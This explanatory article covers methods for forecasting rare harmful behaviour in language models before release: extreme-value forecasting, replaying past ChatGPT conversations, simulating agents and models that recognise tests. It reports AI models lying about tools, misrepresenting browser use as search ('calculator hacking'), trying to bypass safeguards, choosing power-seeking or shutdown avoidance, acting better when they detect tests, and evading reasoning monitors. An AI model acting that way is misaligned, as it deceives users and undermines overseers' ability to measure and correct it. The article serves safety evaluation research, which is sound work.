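Sycophancy was common enough for the problem to become clear within days, so OpenAI needed a different test more than a bigger one. Other failures are too rare for a small test to find. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous output on each query, a test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance (0.999999^10,000) of producing none. In ten million queries, the output should appear about ten times.

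A tester would need about three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing such an output at least once. If ten thousand tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just below that would still produce almost 3,000 failures in ten million queries, which is a serious problem if a failure means a deleted database or instructions for making a weapon.

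### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate such risks from a small sample. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and one that does so once in a billion will both nearly always look safe in a single pass-or-fail test, so the test discards useful information about how much they differ.

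The method looks at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches, which is a forecast for the riskiest of n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The statistics of extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. The line is equivalent to

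−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that come from the fit. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks, so Q(n) rises towards 1.

For a simplified example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln Q(n) falls by a quarter, and the formula makes it fall by another quarter with every further tenfold increase:

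| Number of queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Riskiest query's elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5% |

The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000, mostly by calculating the chance that a Claude model would give one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been off by much more.

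A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, had an average error of about 250-fold. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the riskiest queries. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In a smaller test with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would produce harmful instructions on more than half of attempts. They also forecast whether any of thousands of system prompts would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, the model answered multiple-choice questions and might act differently in real work.

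Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The method can estimate this combined risk as well.

The largest deployment in these experiments was at most 1,000 times the size of the sample. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones extends the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. The result also depends heavily on which ten queries are the riskiest in the sample. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but people who want harmful answers will change their approach when one fails.

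### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI now also tests new models on past ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of replies showing each kind to forecast how often it would occur after release, then checked the forecasts by grading real replies from the released model in the same way.

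They studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release and revised them afterwards, when they had made the simulation more realistic, but nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
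|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The new model was better than its predecessor in some respects and worse in others, and a user would have had trouble guessing which. The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, also tripled, but the simulation forecast that it would almost disappear. That forecast was 21 times too low.

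The wrong forecast for emotional reliance is more relevant to the GPT-4o case, since both concern how a model affects the people who confide in it. The forecast was for a slight fall, but the observed rate was two and a half times the old one. One category isn't enough to show that the method is bad at detecting this sort of harm, but it is a reason not to rely on the method alone to catch another sycophantic update.

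OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several GPT-5 models was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least that factor, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that caused trouble in the past, did so in 7.

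For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed a lot, but a developer doesn't know in advance which those will be. The simulation is therefore more useful for giving early warning of large changes than for predicting exact rates. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

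Outside researchers can't see private conversations, so the team repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the method still gives people outside OpenAI a way to check rough claims about a model.

### Simulating agents

An agent is harder to test on past work because it changes files and calls other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using the original records and a copy of the code. When a second model had to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

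OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to employees' work with the coding agent Codex. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in more than 54,000 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to bypass an automatic safeguard that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to bypass 5% of the time. Both results come from simulation, and only records of real use can show whether the improvement carried over.

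### New uses and unmeasured behaviour

Replayed conversations show what people asked the old model, but they may ask a new one different things. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Changes in what people asked caused only modest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. But GPT-5.4 replaced a similar chatbot, and a model with new abilities could attract quite different requests.

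A forecast also covers only the behaviour that somebody has decided to measure. OpenAI has a model search the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A test on old data showed that this search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, which introduced it. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI has also searched past conversations for moments when users' mood worsened, then checked whether the model had done something wrong. Such a search could easily miss sycophancy, because flattery tends to please people.

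Replaying conversations doesn't solve the problem of rare outputs either. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that such awareness had already affected the results of behavioural tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but in only 0.1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 99% of test questions, the measured rate will be about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the real one.

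Replayed conversations reduce this problem because they come from real users. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of conventional tests for misbehaviour, compared with about 0.1% of real and simulated conversations.

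Newer models show more awareness of being tested. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's responses when the model reasoned at length. Since GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more, Mowshowitz concludes that future versions will probably always detect when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. The GPT-6.2 system card reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This could weaken the simulations too, because their graders rely on that reasoning to detect several kinds of misbehaviour.

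### Fixed versions and advance notice

A developer could also let users keep the old version until they choose to switch. Users' knowledge of where it fails would then stay useful, and a company could try the new version on its own work before switching. Anyone who had stayed with the earlier GPT-4o would have avoided the sycophantic update.

A product's behaviour can change even when its model doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt and to what people asked may explain part of this. A stable product would therefore need a fixed system prompt and fixed tools as well as a fixed model. A fixed version would also keep its faults, so developers would still need a way to withdraw a dangerous one.

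Advance notice is easier to provide, and OpenAI has become more open about updates that keep a model's name. It published safety results for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports them for an October update. But a developer can warn users only about changes it has noticed, so an advance announcement of the April 2025 update wouldn't have mentioned sycophancy.

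Notice of an update is most useful to people who can test the new version themselves. Suppose a company keeps 100 typical tasks with known answers, all of which the old version gets right. If the update introduces a fault that affects 5% of such tasks, rerunning them has a 99% chance of revealing it. If the fault affects one task in 1,000, the chance is about 10%.
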